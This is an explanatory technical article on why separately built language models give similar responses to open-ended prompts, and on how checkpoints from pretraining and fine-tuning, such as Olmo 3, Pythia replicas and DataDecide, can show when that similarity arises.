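# Tracking when language models converge on the same responses during pretraining and fine-tuning

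## What cross-model convergence is and where in training it could arise

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others build such models separately, yet their replies often look alike even when a prompt has no single right answer, such as a request for a slogan or a figure of speech. Cross-model convergence here means that different models give more similar responses to the same prompt than a stated baseline predicts. This matters in practice to anyone who consults several models to get different opinions. It is less clear where the similarity comes from. Developers train a model in stages that use different data and targets, and the similarity could arise at any stage.

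The best-known measurement is *Artificial Hivemind* by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), one of four best papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. The paper draws on WildChat, a public collection of conversations between users and chatbots, from which it takes 37,426 short English messages that users had sent to GPT-4. GPT-4o was then used to identify the messages with more than one valid answer. These 26,070 messages make up the open-ended part of the paper's dataset, Infinity-Chat. More than half ask for some kind of creative writing, and others ask for ideas, explanations or advice.

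To compare models, Jiang and colleagues used 100 of these prompts and had three annotators check whether each was open-ended. A majority agreed that 89 were, and in about 35% of the ratings the annotator thought more than 20 different reasonable answers existed. Over 70 models then answered each prompt 50 times, though the main analysis covers 25 of the largest or strongest, none newer than the first half of 2025. The 50 answers can differ because a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and the software draws one at random. The researchers left those probabilities unsharpened (a temperature of 1.0) and cut off only the unlikely tail (top-p of 0.9), which left plenty of room for variety.

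OpenAI's embedding model text-embedding-3-small turned each response into a vector, a long list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when the texts are unrelated. Random pairs from the whole pool of responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, one model's 50 responses to a prompt had an average similarity above 0.8 (70% over the full list of models, which includes many small ones). Responses from two different models to the same prompt averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models.

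The paper's main example is the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time". Jiang and colleagues saw two clusters in a two-dimensional plot of 1,250 responses from 25 models, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Other responses overlapped word for word. When asked to describe iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same nine-word motto for a self-help page, which is less surprising because the same company made both.

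The team also pooled all 1,250 responses to each prompt and picked out the 50 most alike. If every model kept to its own answers, those 50 would come from a single model, but on average they came from about eight. In a separate test with 42 models and 30 prompts, responses to the same wording had a similarity of 0.821, and responses to a paraphrase of it still had 0.781, so the similarity does not depend on one particular wording. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute the strength of this evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, arguing that much of the measured similarity is what any set of answers to the same prompt would show.

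### Convergence is not repetition

*Artificial Hivemind* reports both within-model repetition and cross-model convergence, which are easy to confuse. Within-model repetition means that one model gives similar responses when a user samples the same prompt many times. It doesn't imply that different models give similar responses. For example, if model A answers the time prompt with a river in all 50 samples and model B answers with a weaver in all 50, each model repeats itself but the two don't converge.

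Real pairs of models fall in between. In the paper's full results, responses from the November 2024 version of GPT-4o have an average similarity of 0.88 to each other, and those from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet have 0.89. Between the two models, the average is only 0.75. Each model is highly repetitive, but the other doesn't share much of what it repeats. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 are more alike, with an average similarity of 0.81.

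The two quantities are linked, though, and the link matters for anyone who wants to follow them through training. Write pᵢ for the share of model A's responses that use idea i, and qᵢ for the same share in model B. Two responses from A match with probability Σpᵢ². One response from A and one from B match with probability Σpᵢqᵢ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

Σpᵢqᵢ ≤ √(Σpᵢ² × Σqᵢ²),

so two models can agree with each other no more often than the geometric mean of how often each agrees with itself. The same bound holds, up to a small correction, for average cosines. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have reached about 0.88 and stopped well short.

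Repetition therefore sets a ceiling on agreement but does not determine it. Suppose two models each split their responses evenly between the river and the weaver. Each matches itself half the time, and they match each other half the time. If training then pushes each model to use a single metaphor, repetition rises to 1, but agreement rises to 1 only if both use the same metaphor and falls to 0 otherwise. Evidence that models grow more repetitive during fine-tuning is therefore not enough to show that they converge.

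The results by model size hint at the same entanglement. Alibaba released its Qwen2.5 models in sizes from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, also known as weights). Average similarity with GPT-4o rises at every step up in size, from 0.67 for the smallest model to 0.79 for the largest. But repetition rises too. The smallest model's responses have an average similarity above 0.8 with each other on 24% of prompts, compared with 74% for the largest. Larger models may share more ideas, or small models may just write muddled answers that resemble little else, including one another. The same ambiguity arises when comparing an early stage of training, when a model still writes clumsily, with a later one.

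### How a language model is made

Most developers publish little about their training. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, is an exception. *Olmo 3* by Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) documents one of its model families from the first stage of training to the last, and serves here as the worked example. Other developers' recipes differ in detail.

**Pretraining** comes first and takes up most of the work. The weights start out random. The software shows the model a stretch of text and compares the probabilities it assigns to the next token with the token that actually follows. For a text x₁, x₂, … the penalty is

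−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which is large when the model gave the true next token a low probability. After each batch of text the software nudges the weights in the direction that shrinks the penalty. Olmo 3 went through up to 5.9 trillion tokens in this way, mostly material from web crawls along with a large set of academic PDFs. At this stage an answer earns nothing for being helpful or correct. The training rewards a match with the text in the collection, and where that text is varied, the best prediction is a spread of probabilities over the variants. If most writers who compare time to something choose a river, a model that predicts them well will favour rivers.

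The software periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Researchers can later load a checkpoint and prompt it as if training had stopped there.

Towards the end of pretraining, many developers change the data but keep the same objective, a phase called **midtraining**. Olmo 3's midtraining mix has 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the pretraining total, and emphasizes code, mathematics and questions with answers. The model is then trained on a final 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on its size, to handle long documents. The result is the base model, which has not yet been fine-tuned to follow instructions.

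Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and written-out reasoning into Olmo 3's midtraining mix to lay the groundwork for later stages, so an Olmo 3 base model has already been trained on examples of how an assistant replies. A study that treats "before fine-tuning" as "before any assistant-style text" may therefore attribute a habit to ordinary web text when it came from the midtraining mix.

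**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** keeps next-token prediction but changes the material again. Each example now consists of an instruction and a written answer, and developers usually calculate the penalty only on the answer. Training therefore rewards the model for giving that particular answer a high probability. This is harmless for a sum, but for an open-ended request it can raise the probability of one metaphor while the example gives no support to dozens of others that are just as good. Who wrote the answers therefore matters a great deal. The SFT data for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 include synthetic examples, which are written by other models.

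**Preference optimisation** trains the model on comparisons between answers instead of single answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the form that Olmo 3 uses, each example holds a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and measures the change against a frozen copy of the model from before the stage. The model thus learns whatever separates preferred from rejected answers across many pairs, which may be accuracy, tone or length. Ai2's team adjusted the lengths of the answers in the pairs to make the Instruct version of Olmo 3 write more concisely.

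**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** does not use written answers. The model produces its own attempts, a program checks them, and training makes successful attempts more probable. The program might compare a final number with the known solution, run code against tests, or confirm that a reply follows a required format. No program can verify a metaphor about time, so RLVR alone affects open-ended writing only indirectly. However, Olmo 3's reinforcement learning also covers general chat, where the reward cannot come from such a check.

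Ai2's Think and Instruct versions pass through all three fine-tuning stages, while its RL-Zero version goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, training took about 47 days up to the base model and about nine days for the three fine-tuning stages.

### Why finished models cannot show when the similarity arose

A finished model reflects every stage of its training, so the similarity of 0.75 between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have arisen in several ways. Their base models may already have been at 0.75, with fine-tuning changing little. They may have been much less similar until fine-tuning on similar data brought them closer. They may even have been more similar until the two companies fine-tuned them toward different ideas of a good assistant. Nobody outside the two companies can tell which happened, because neither has released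 the earlier weights.

Jiang and colleagues say the causes of convergence are unclear. They list possible causes ranging from pretraining data to contamination with synthetic text, and leave testing models without instruction training to future work.

A finished model's score doesn't show which stage of training produced it. *How2Everything* (2026) tests models, including checkpoints of OLMo 2 (the predecessor of Olmo 3), on writing step-by-step instructions for everyday procedures. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 10.4 at the end of pretraining, 22.3 after midtraining, and 27.4 after fine-tuning. Most of the gain after pretraining came from midtraining, although the task's resemblance to instruction following might suggest fine-tuning. In the 1-billion-parameter version, fine-tuning slightly lowered the score, from 6.4 to 6.0. These scores measure quality rather than similarity, so they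 don't show where convergence arises, but it too could arise at a different stage from the one that seems most natural.

With checkpoints from two or more models, a researcher can give each one the same prompts and measure how similarity between the models changes during training. The timing can rule out some explanations. If the responses already agree beyond the baseline at the end of pretraining, SFT did not start the agreement, though it may have strengthened it. If agreement first appears after SFT, a pretraining origin is less likely but still possible, because a base model may continue a question with more questions, and its responses may not reveal a preference until instruction training teaches it to answer.

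Knowing the stage at which convergence appears also doesn't identify what in that stage caused it. SFT introduces new text and a new format together, and DPO changes the objective as well. Each stage also builds on the previous one. In the OLMo 2 training runs that *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes, SFT starts from the midtrained weights, DPO from the final SFT model, and RLVR from the final DPO model. A shift during DPO may therefore depend on the answers that SFT had already made likely.

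The more often a training run saves its weights, the more precisely researchers can date a change. Many public releases include only one model per stage, which can show that similarity rose during SFT but not when. The runs in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates in midtraining and SFT, every 500 in DPO and every 200 steps in RLVR. Checkpoints from within a stage let researchers test whether responses converged early or gradually throughout the stage. Even so, a shift within the first 1,000 SFT updates, each of which processes a whole batch of examples, would appear only as a difference between the starting weights and the first checkpoint.

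## Choosing the models and checkpoints to compare

Which models and checkpoints to compare depends on the suspected cause of convergence. At least five causes are plausible, and they differ in when they should increase similarity and between which models.

### Five candidate causes

Models may resemble each other because they all learn to predict similar text. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) measured the probability that each of over 1,400 pretraining checkpoints gave to words in natural sentences. Three quantities explained up to 98% of the variation: how common the word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close its meaning is to the rest of the sentence. They explained the most early in training and less later, but after the first 128 steps they always explained at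 least half of the variation. Two models that follow the same statistics will agree to some degree even if their developers had no contact. However, the result only covers single words, and two models can agree about most words in a sentence and still produce different metaphors. If learning from similar text is the main cause of the resemblance, base models should already agree beyond the baseline, even when their developers used different collections of human writing.

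Another candidate is text that earlier models wrote. It reaches base models through web crawls, and developers also add it deliberately. Ettinger and colleagues label more than half the tokens in Olmo 3's midtraining mix as synthetic. For instance, GPT-4o-mini turned Reddit posts into multiple-choice questions, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 rewrote mathematical web pages. This text could pass the phrasing of a few models on to many others. If it does, models trained on recent crawls should be more similar to each other than models trained on old ones, and similarity should rise during midtraining if the mix contains a lot of synthetic text.

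Fine-tuning can make models converge more directly, because developers often train one model on answers written by another, called the teacher. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), the SFT answers for the Think version of Olmo 3 came from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, while those for the Instruct version came from a wider set of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. If shared teachers or shared data cause convergence, similarity should rise sharply during SFT, especially between models with the same teacher.

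Preference optimisation could make different models' responses more similar if the people or models that judge answers consistently favour the same style. In that case, similarity should rise during DPO, whoever wrote the answers.

The last candidate is the answer format. Two responses can score as similar because both open with the same courtesy and use the same kind of list. When Ettinger and colleagues put the special tokens that mark turns in a chat into some midtraining data, the model began to emit those tokens in its answers. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.4 to 0, mostly because the scoring software could no longer read the answers. With the same chat layout in ordinary text, the score was 46.0. A similarity curve could also jump because of a change in format alone.

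The table shows the curve expected from each cause acting alone. The entries follow from what each stage trains on, and no experiment has yet confirmed them all.

| Candidate cause | Pretraining | Midtraining | SFT | Preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared text statistics and objective | Rises above the baseline, even with different human-written corpora | Little change | Little change, or a rise as the model starts to answer instead of continuing the prompt | Little change |
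| Text from earlier models | Rises only with recent crawls | Rises if the mix contains such text | Little change | Little change |
| Shared fine-tuning data or teachers | Stays at the baseline | Rises if the mix contains instruction data | Rises sharply, most for pairs with the same teacher | Rises if the same model wrote the preferred answers |
| Preference optimisation | Stays at the baseline | Stays at the baseline | Stays at the baseline | Rises, whoever wrote the answers |
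| Answer format | Depends on the prompt | Depends on the prompt | Rises at the first checkpoints, but not if every model has to use the same format | Rises if the stage rewards one layout |

Some of these curves coincide. When both corpora are recent crawls, shared statistics and text from earlier models both produce a rise during pretraining, so a researcher needs an older corpus to tell them apart. During midtraining, text from earlier models and shared teachers are almost the same, because the mix can contain answers that the developer reuses for SFT.

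During SFT, a shared teacher and a shared format would each produce an early jump, because the first examples introduce both. Karouzos and colleagues tested one part of the format by making the Think models answer without written reasoning. The variety within each model's answers did not return, which suggests that the reasoning step isn't the source of within-model repetition. The test doesn't show whether the rest of the chat layout makes different models look alike.

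The overlap at DPO is harder to remove. For Olmo 3 Think, Ai2 took every preferred answer from Qwen 3 32B and every rejected one from the smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. If Olmo 3 comes to resemble other models at this stage, the cause could be the training on comparisons or the use of Qwen's answers as the preferred ones. Ettinger and colleagues report that further SFT on Qwen 3 32B's answers made the model worse, while DPO on the preference pairs improved it. DPO therefore did more than make the model imitate those answers, but Qwen may still have influenced its style. A cleaner test would keep the method and change the model that writes the preferred answers.

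### What the compared models share

Training runs that differ only in their random seed, called seed replicas, have the most in common. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extends Pythia, a suite of ten models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text. It adds nine runs for each of the five smallest sizes, with the same code, settings and data but different seeds. The seed sets the initial weights and the make-up of each batch, so a difference between two replicas can come from either.

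These models have had no fine-tuning, and the Pile dates from 2020, before chatbots were in wide use. If replicas still agree beyond the baseline, shared text and a shared objective are enough to produce agreement. The comparison can't show how much the particular text matters, because all replicas were trained on the same documents. Agreement between replicas is also a reference point for models trained on different data, which would not normally agree more than replicas do. This reference point has to be measured at each checkpoint, because *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that agreement between replicas rises, falls and partly recovers during pretraining.

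The main weakness of public replicas is their small size. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, each with 21 checkpoints, but nobody outside that project can download them. A base model with 410 million parameters rarely writes a usable slogan, so work on replicas mostly compares probabilities or multiple-choice answers. The MultiBERTs, 25 replicas of Google's older BERT model, are even less suited to studying open-ended writing, because BERT fills in missing words rather than continuing a text.

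A researcher can next keep the data the same and change the architecture. Michaelov and colleagues trained the Parc models for this purpose, with six seeds for each of three architectures. One is the transformer, used in nearly all current language models, in which each token can draw directly on earlier ones. The other two, Mamba and RWKV, carry forward a running summary of the text instead. For a given seed, all three read the same sequences at the same steps and use the same tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. If different architectures agree as closely as replicas do, architecture explains little of the agreement. Michaelov and colleagues found roughly this for word probabilities, although each run covered only about 2 billion tokens.

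Models with different pretraining data have even less in common. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built the *DataDecide* suite to predict which corpus would give the best large model, but it also suits questions about convergence. It covers 25 corpora, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds, for a total of 1,050 models. The same rules determine settings such as batch size for every model, so two models of the same size differ mainly in their training text.

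Several of the corpora match particular causes:

- C4 comes from a web crawl of April 2019, over three years before ChatGPT. Models that learned from it can show how much agreement arises with very little model-written text.
- One version of the Dolma 1.7 corpus leaves out Flan, a collection of instructions with answers. Comparing it with the full version tests whether a modest amount of instruction data in pretraining raises similarity.
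- Three mixtures combine Dolma 1.7 with another corpus, DCLM-Baseline, in steps of 25 percentage points. If shared text drives agreement, similarity to a model trained purely on DCLM-Baseline should grow with its share of the mixture.
- For one corpus the team trained its quality filter on instruction data from Tülu 3, an Ai2 fine-tuning project. The filter keeps web pages that resemble such data, which may bring a base model closer to an assistant before any fine-tuning.

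The Flan comparison is cleaner than the one with C4, because C4 also differs from newer corpora in its filtering. Corpora with different names may also share text, since most of the 25 draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Only the 1-billion-parameter models have three complete runs, because Magnusson and colleagues stopped the second and third seeds of smaller models after 25% of the compute budget.

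The remaining comparison keeps the base model fixed and varies the fine-tuning. Karouzos and colleagues did this with 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, covering the base model and its Think, Instruct and RL-Zero versions. All of them share the same pretraining, so any difference between the versions must come from fine-tuning. Their similarity is harder to interpret because they inherit much of it from the base model.

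To learn whether fine-tuning makes unrelated models converge, a researcher needs different base models fine-tuned on the same data. Public releases come close. Ai2 applied its Tülu 3 recipe to Meta's Llama 3.1, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes an Instruct model that Ai2 built from its own base model, following Tülu 3's practices. The recipes are similar but not identical, so comparing the two models can suggest an effect of fine-tuning but can't measure it exactly.

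The suites differ widely in how finely they divide up training:

| Suite | Parameters | Training runs | Saved checkpoints | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia and PolyPythias | 14M to 12B | Ten seeds per size up to 410M, one for larger sizes | 154 per run: the start, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on to 512, then every 1,000 steps to 143,000 | van der Wal and colleagues |
| MultiBERTs | One size | 25 seeds | 28 intermediate checkpoints for five runs, none between the start and step 20,000 | van der Wal and colleagues; Fehlauer and colleagues |
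| Parc | 130M to 169M | Six seeds for each of three architectures | 73 per run, over 4,000 steps | Michaelov and colleagues |
| DataDecide | 4M to 1B | Three seeds per size for each of 25 corpora | Over 30,000 in total | Magnusson and colleagues |
| OLMo 2 | 7B, 13B and 32B | One pretraining run per size | Thousands in total | *2 OLMo 2 Furious* |
| Olmo 3 | 7B and 32B | One pretraining run per size, then several fine-tuned versions | All intermediate checkpoints | Ettinger and colleagues |

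Pythia's checkpoint spacing is the most useful for studying very early events. The gap in the MultiBERTs checkpoints covers the whole period in which Pythia replicas first become alike. The OLMo models are better for comparing written answers because they are large enough to produce them. Ai2 and the Pythia teams also publish their training data, and van der Wal and colleagues release it in the shuffled order that each seed used. A researcher can therefore check whether a phrase had appeared in the data by a given checkpoint.

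Ettinger and colleagues name Marin, Apertus and K2-V2 as other fully open families. Including them makes it possible to compare models from different organisations, which Ai2's models alone do not allow. K2-V2, which has 70 billion parameters, received an updated pretraining checkpoint in January 2026.

### Aligning two training runs

Researchers need a common scale to say that similarity appeared earlier in one training run than in another. They can use steps (updates to the weights), tokens, compute, or loss (the average penalty for poor predictions), and their choice can reverse which run shows similarity first.

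Which of two models converges first can depend on whether training is measured in steps or tokens. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model processes about 4 million tokens per step, and the 32-billion-parameter model about 8 million. In a hypothetical case, similarity to a third model first exceeds the baseline at step 150,000 in the smaller model and step 100,000 in the larger one. The larger model is then first by steps, but the smaller is first by tokens, at about 600 billion compared with 800 billion.

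Compute widens the gap. Magnusson and colleagues use the standard approximation

C = 6ND,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. In the example, the larger model had used about 1.5 × 10²³ operations at its onset and the smaller one about 2.5 × 10²², a sixfold difference.

The same problem occurs in real runs. Fehlauer and colleagues found that Pythia replicas from 14 million to 410 million parameters go through their phases of agreement at roughly the same steps. All sizes use the same batch size, so the token counts match too. The largest of these models needs about 29 times as much compute as the smallest to reach any given step, so the small models appear to be far ahead when agreement is plotted against compute instead of steps.

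Comparing checkpoints by token count instead of step count doesn't always align models' phases of learning. Michaelov and colleagues compared Pythia with models that were trained on OpenWebText, another public corpus, and processed only a quarter as many tokens per step. These models generally entered the same phases in fewer steps, so converting steps to tokens widened the gap between the two groups.

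Aligning by loss compares models that predict text equally well. This is useful when one model still writes clumsily and the other doesn't. The researcher has to measure both models on the same text and allow for their tokenisers. Ettinger and colleagues divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, so the result doesn't depend on how a tokeniser splits it. But if models converge because they all get better at predicting the same text, comparing them at equal loss hides part of that convergence.

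The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, complicates all four scales. Developers lower it towards the end of a run, and the model's performance improves as it falls. According to Ettinger and colleagues, this makes a checkpoint from the middle of a run hard to judge. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they can train a copy of the checkpoint while lowering the learning rate to zero, then test that copy. This would take too much compute for the 32-billion-parameter model, so they averaged the weights of four checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. Without such a correction, a late rise in similarity may come from the falling learning rate rather than the text the model was training on at the time.

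For replicas of one size, the choice of scale for comparing checkpoints hardly matters, because steps, tokens and compute all put the checkpoints in the same order. When model sizes or batch sizes differ, tokens are the natural scale for a cause that works through exposure to text, and a second plot against loss shows whether skill explains the result. None of these scales carries over into fine-tuning, where each stage trains on a different kind of example, so it is safer to plot each stage separately by the number of examples the model has seen.

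### Models that are not independent

Karouzos and colleagues point out that Ai2 started SFT for Olmo 3 Instruct from the Think model's SFT weights. Ai2 did this because, in a test on an intermediate 7-billion-parameter version, starting from the Think weights raised the average benchmark score from 44.5 to 47.8. Think and Instruct are therefore not two separate branches from the base model, although their names suggest that they are.

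The first Instruct checkpoint has therefore been through two rounds of SFT. To measure the effect of the Instruct data, a researcher should compare this checkpoint with the Think SFT checkpoint, because a comparison with the base model would also include changes from the Think data. Similarity between Think and Instruct is weak evidence of convergence, since Instruct was trained from Think. Karouzos and colleagues found more variety in the Instruct SFT model's answers than in the Think SFT model's, but they acknowledge that this may be partly an effect of retraining a model whose answers had already become less varied.

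Some final checkpoints are merged from more than one run. Ai2 made the midtrained 32-billion-parameter model by averaging the weights of two midtraining runs with different seeds, and the final Think SFT model by combining two checkpoints trained with different learning rates. A jump between the last checkpoint of a run and the released model may come from this merging. The two midtraining runs can also serve as replicas for that stage, which are otherwise rarely public at this size.

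Agreement between Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 can't count as agreement between two independent models. The two have different base models, but they come from the same developer and share data. Examples from Tülu 3's SFT set make up about 1% of Olmo 3's midtraining mix, so even Olmo 3's RL-Zero version, which skips SFT, has learned from them. Olmo 3's Instruct data also build on OLMo 2's, and OLMo 2's fine-tuning followed Tülu 3's approach.

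Models from different developers aren't necessarily independent. If Olmo 3 resembles Qwen 3, the obvious explanation is that Qwen 3 generated part of Olmo 3's midtraining data and the preferred answers for its DPO training. Test prompts can also overlap with training data. Jiang and colleagues took theirs from WildChat, and the SFT data for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model include about 83,000 WildChat prompts. Anyone testing Olmo 3 on Jiang and colleagues' prompts should first remove the ones it trained on, because its responses to those may reflect a teacher model's answers to the same prompts.

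Release dates are a poor substitute for training time. Ai2 produced Olmo 3.1 Think by continuing the reinforcement learning run of Olmo 3 Think from 750 to 2,300 steps, so it belongs on the Olmo 3 Think curve as a later checkpoint, not in a new generation. Some of the DataDecide models, released in 2025, were trained on no text newer than April 2019. For a test of whether model-written text makes models alike, the relevant date is that of the newest text in the corpus. Trends across model generations are also affected, because developers often give only a release date.

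## Measuring agreement during pretraining

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token even before it can write a usable answer. Fehlauer and colleagues used these probabilities to measure agreement between seed replicas from the start of training, and found that it rose, fell and then partly recovered.

### Comparing next-token probabilities

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose two replicas read the same opening text. Write p(x) for the probability that the first gives to x as the next token, and q(x) for the probability that the second gives it. The divergence is

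KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)],

which is 0 when the distributions are identical and grows as they separate. If only three tokens are possible, and the replicas give them (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), then

0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693 ≈ 0.085.

The divergence is in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. Swapping the two replicas gives 0.092 instead, so the order matters slightly. The divergence gets large when one replica assigns almost no probability to a token that has a non-negligible probability under the other. For example, if the second replica's probabilities were (0.7, 0.299, 0.001), it would match the first exactly on the most likely token, but the divergence would be 0.38.

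Fehlauer and colleagues average the divergence over pairs of replicas and over many contexts, then negate the average so that a higher score means more agreement. The highest possible score is 0, and the example above scores −0.085. A high score doesn't mean that the models predict text well, because two models that assign equal probability to every token would also score 0.

Earlier studies mostly measured agreement between two models by calculating the correlation r between their surprisals across the tokens of a long text. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so a well-predicted token has a low surprisal. Fehlauer and colleagues describe two cases in which r is misleading.

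Untrained models spread probability almost evenly over their vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, every surprisal is close to 15.6 bits, and the small variation around that value comes from each model's random starting weights. This variation is unrelated between two models, so r is near 0 even though their distributions are almost the same.

The opposite error occurs when two models both predict from word frequency alone but differ in temperature, which sets how strongly they favour common words. A temperature of T changes each surprisal to

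−log p_T(x) = −(1/T) log p(x) + c,

where c is the same for every token. The two models' surprisals then lie on a straight line, and r is 1 whatever T is. Raising the temperature of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to 2 gives about (0.52, 0.28, 0.20). The divergence is 0.07 nats, nearly as large as in the first example, and the correlation misses it completely.

The divergence can only be computed if both models choose from the same list of tokens. If one tokeniser keeps "weaver" whole and another splits it in two, there is no common set of tokens to sum over. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest first converting the probabilities to ones over bytes or words, but leave that to future work. Michaelov and colleagues avoided the problem by testing only words that were a single token in every model, though they compared the models by correlation rather than divergence.

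### The four phases

Fehlauer and colleagues compared five of the ten PolyPythias seeds at each size from 14 million to 410 million parameters, which gives ten pairs per size. They tested the models on 4,662 tokens sampled from the Pile's validation set. They used checkpoints at roughly every doubling of the step count, up to step 128,000, with about 2.1 million tokens per step.

| Phase | Steps | Tokens processed by the end | What the replicas predict | Agreement |
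|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | 34 million | Nearly equal probabilities for all tokens | Almost constant |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | 0.5 billion | Tokens in proportion to how common they are | Rises steeply |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | 4 billion | Tokens that fit the context, differently in each replica | Falls steeply |
| Slow reconvergence | From 2,000 | 300 billion for the full run | Tokens that fit the context, more alike in larger replicas | Rises slowly, or stays flat in the smallest models |

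The replicas start alike because their initial weights make every output nearly uniform. Little changes up to step 16, perhaps because developers warm up the learning rate, starting it very low and raising it gradually.

The replicas then learn how common each token is, and predict common tokens almost regardless of context. Token frequencies in a large corpus barely depend on the order of the documents, so all replicas learn the same frequencies. They generate text that is very similar across replicas but useless. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, sampled continuations from five models they had trained. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the output consisted of "the", commas and full stops. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of the continuations contained the phrase "of the first". Judged by a similarity score, these models would appear strongly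 convergent.

Agreement falls once the models begin to use context, even though each replica's loss keeps falling. The replicas move closer to the real text but further from each other. For example, suppose the true next-token probabilities are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and two replicas both start at (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). One then moves to (0.7, 0.25, 0.05) and the other to (0.7, 0.05, 0.25). The divergence of the truth from each replica falls from 0.33 to 0.08 nats, while the divergence between the replicas rises from 0 to 0.32 nats. Both replicas are now more accurate about the most likely token, but they make different mistakes about the other two.

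The recovery from about step 2,000 coincides with the formation of induction heads. An attention head is a component that selects which earlier tokens the model draws on. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace", the next "Ada" makes "Lovelace" more likely. Fehlauer and colleagues tracked this ability by testing how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text with 400 preceding tokens than with 50. They suggest that induction heads may also stabilise training. This is plausible because replicas that copy from the same context tend to predict the same token.

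The only evidence for that explanation is a match in timing, and other events happen at about the same step. Van der Wal and colleagues put the end of the learning-rate warm-up at around step 2,000, and cite earlier work in which several other kinds of circuit appear in Pythia models between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Fehlauer and colleagues acknowledge that warm-up may distort the early phases, but note that their three smallest models use the same learning rate and still differ in how much they agree, so warm-up can't be the whole explanation. Training replicas with warm-ups of different lengths would test its effect directly.

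The first three phases take up only 1.4% of the training run. A researcher whose earliest checkpoint comes after step 2,000 would see a slow rise and might conclude that the models had been growing more alike from the start.

### Differences by model size and type of word

Larger replicas reconverge faster. The smallest ones hardly reconverge at all, and finish with about the same score they had before training. The untrained models agree because they have learned nothing, whereas the trained ones have learned a good deal but differ in some of what they have learned.

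The 410-million-parameter result may understate how far normal runs reconverge, because Fehlauer and colleagues' sample includes an unusual run, seed 3, which is in four of the ten pairs. Van der Wal and colleagues identified seeds 3 and 4 at that size as outliers, with sudden spikes in loss and drops in accuracy.

Divergence also varies widely between tokens, which the average doesn't show. In Fehlauer and colleagues' examples, the replicas diverged by only 0.013 nats where the next token was "ptions", a word ending that the preceding letters largely determine. They diverged by about 0.41 nats on tokens in the middle of the ranking, almost five times as much as in the worked example. The highest value was 2.87 nats, for the capitalised fragment "LEY".

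Models kept most of their agreement on common tokens during the divergence phase, but lost it on rare tokens and ended with less than they had before training. Function words such as "the" and "of" finished with more agreement than nouns, verbs and adjectives. Nouns did worst, ending at or below their starting level, and verbs recovered more. Agreement was high on tokens that the trained model predicted with near certainty, but above a surprisal of about one bit, predictability made little difference to agreement.

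Function words are also common, so frequency could explain Fehlauer and colleagues' result. They included both factors in a regression and report that it supports their main findings. Chang and colleagues, however, found that function words tended to vary more between runs after allowing for frequency and other factors, although the effect was inconsistent across types of function word. The studies used different measures. Chang and colleagues compared the whole history of a token's surprisal, so two runs count as different if they learn the token at different times, even if they end up with the same prediction. Both studies found that common tokens vary less.

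Fehlauer and colleagues checked the phases on BLiMP, a test made of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. They calculated how each replica divides its probability between the two sentences, then measured the divergence between replicas. The pattern over training was broadly the same. They also tested the MultiBERTs, whose checkpoints show a divergence followed by a slow recovery. The early checkpoints are missing, so those models can't be used to confirm the early rise or determine when the divergence began.

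### Other measures and larger models

Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers that PolyPythias models choose in multiple-choice tests. They used Cohen's κ, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

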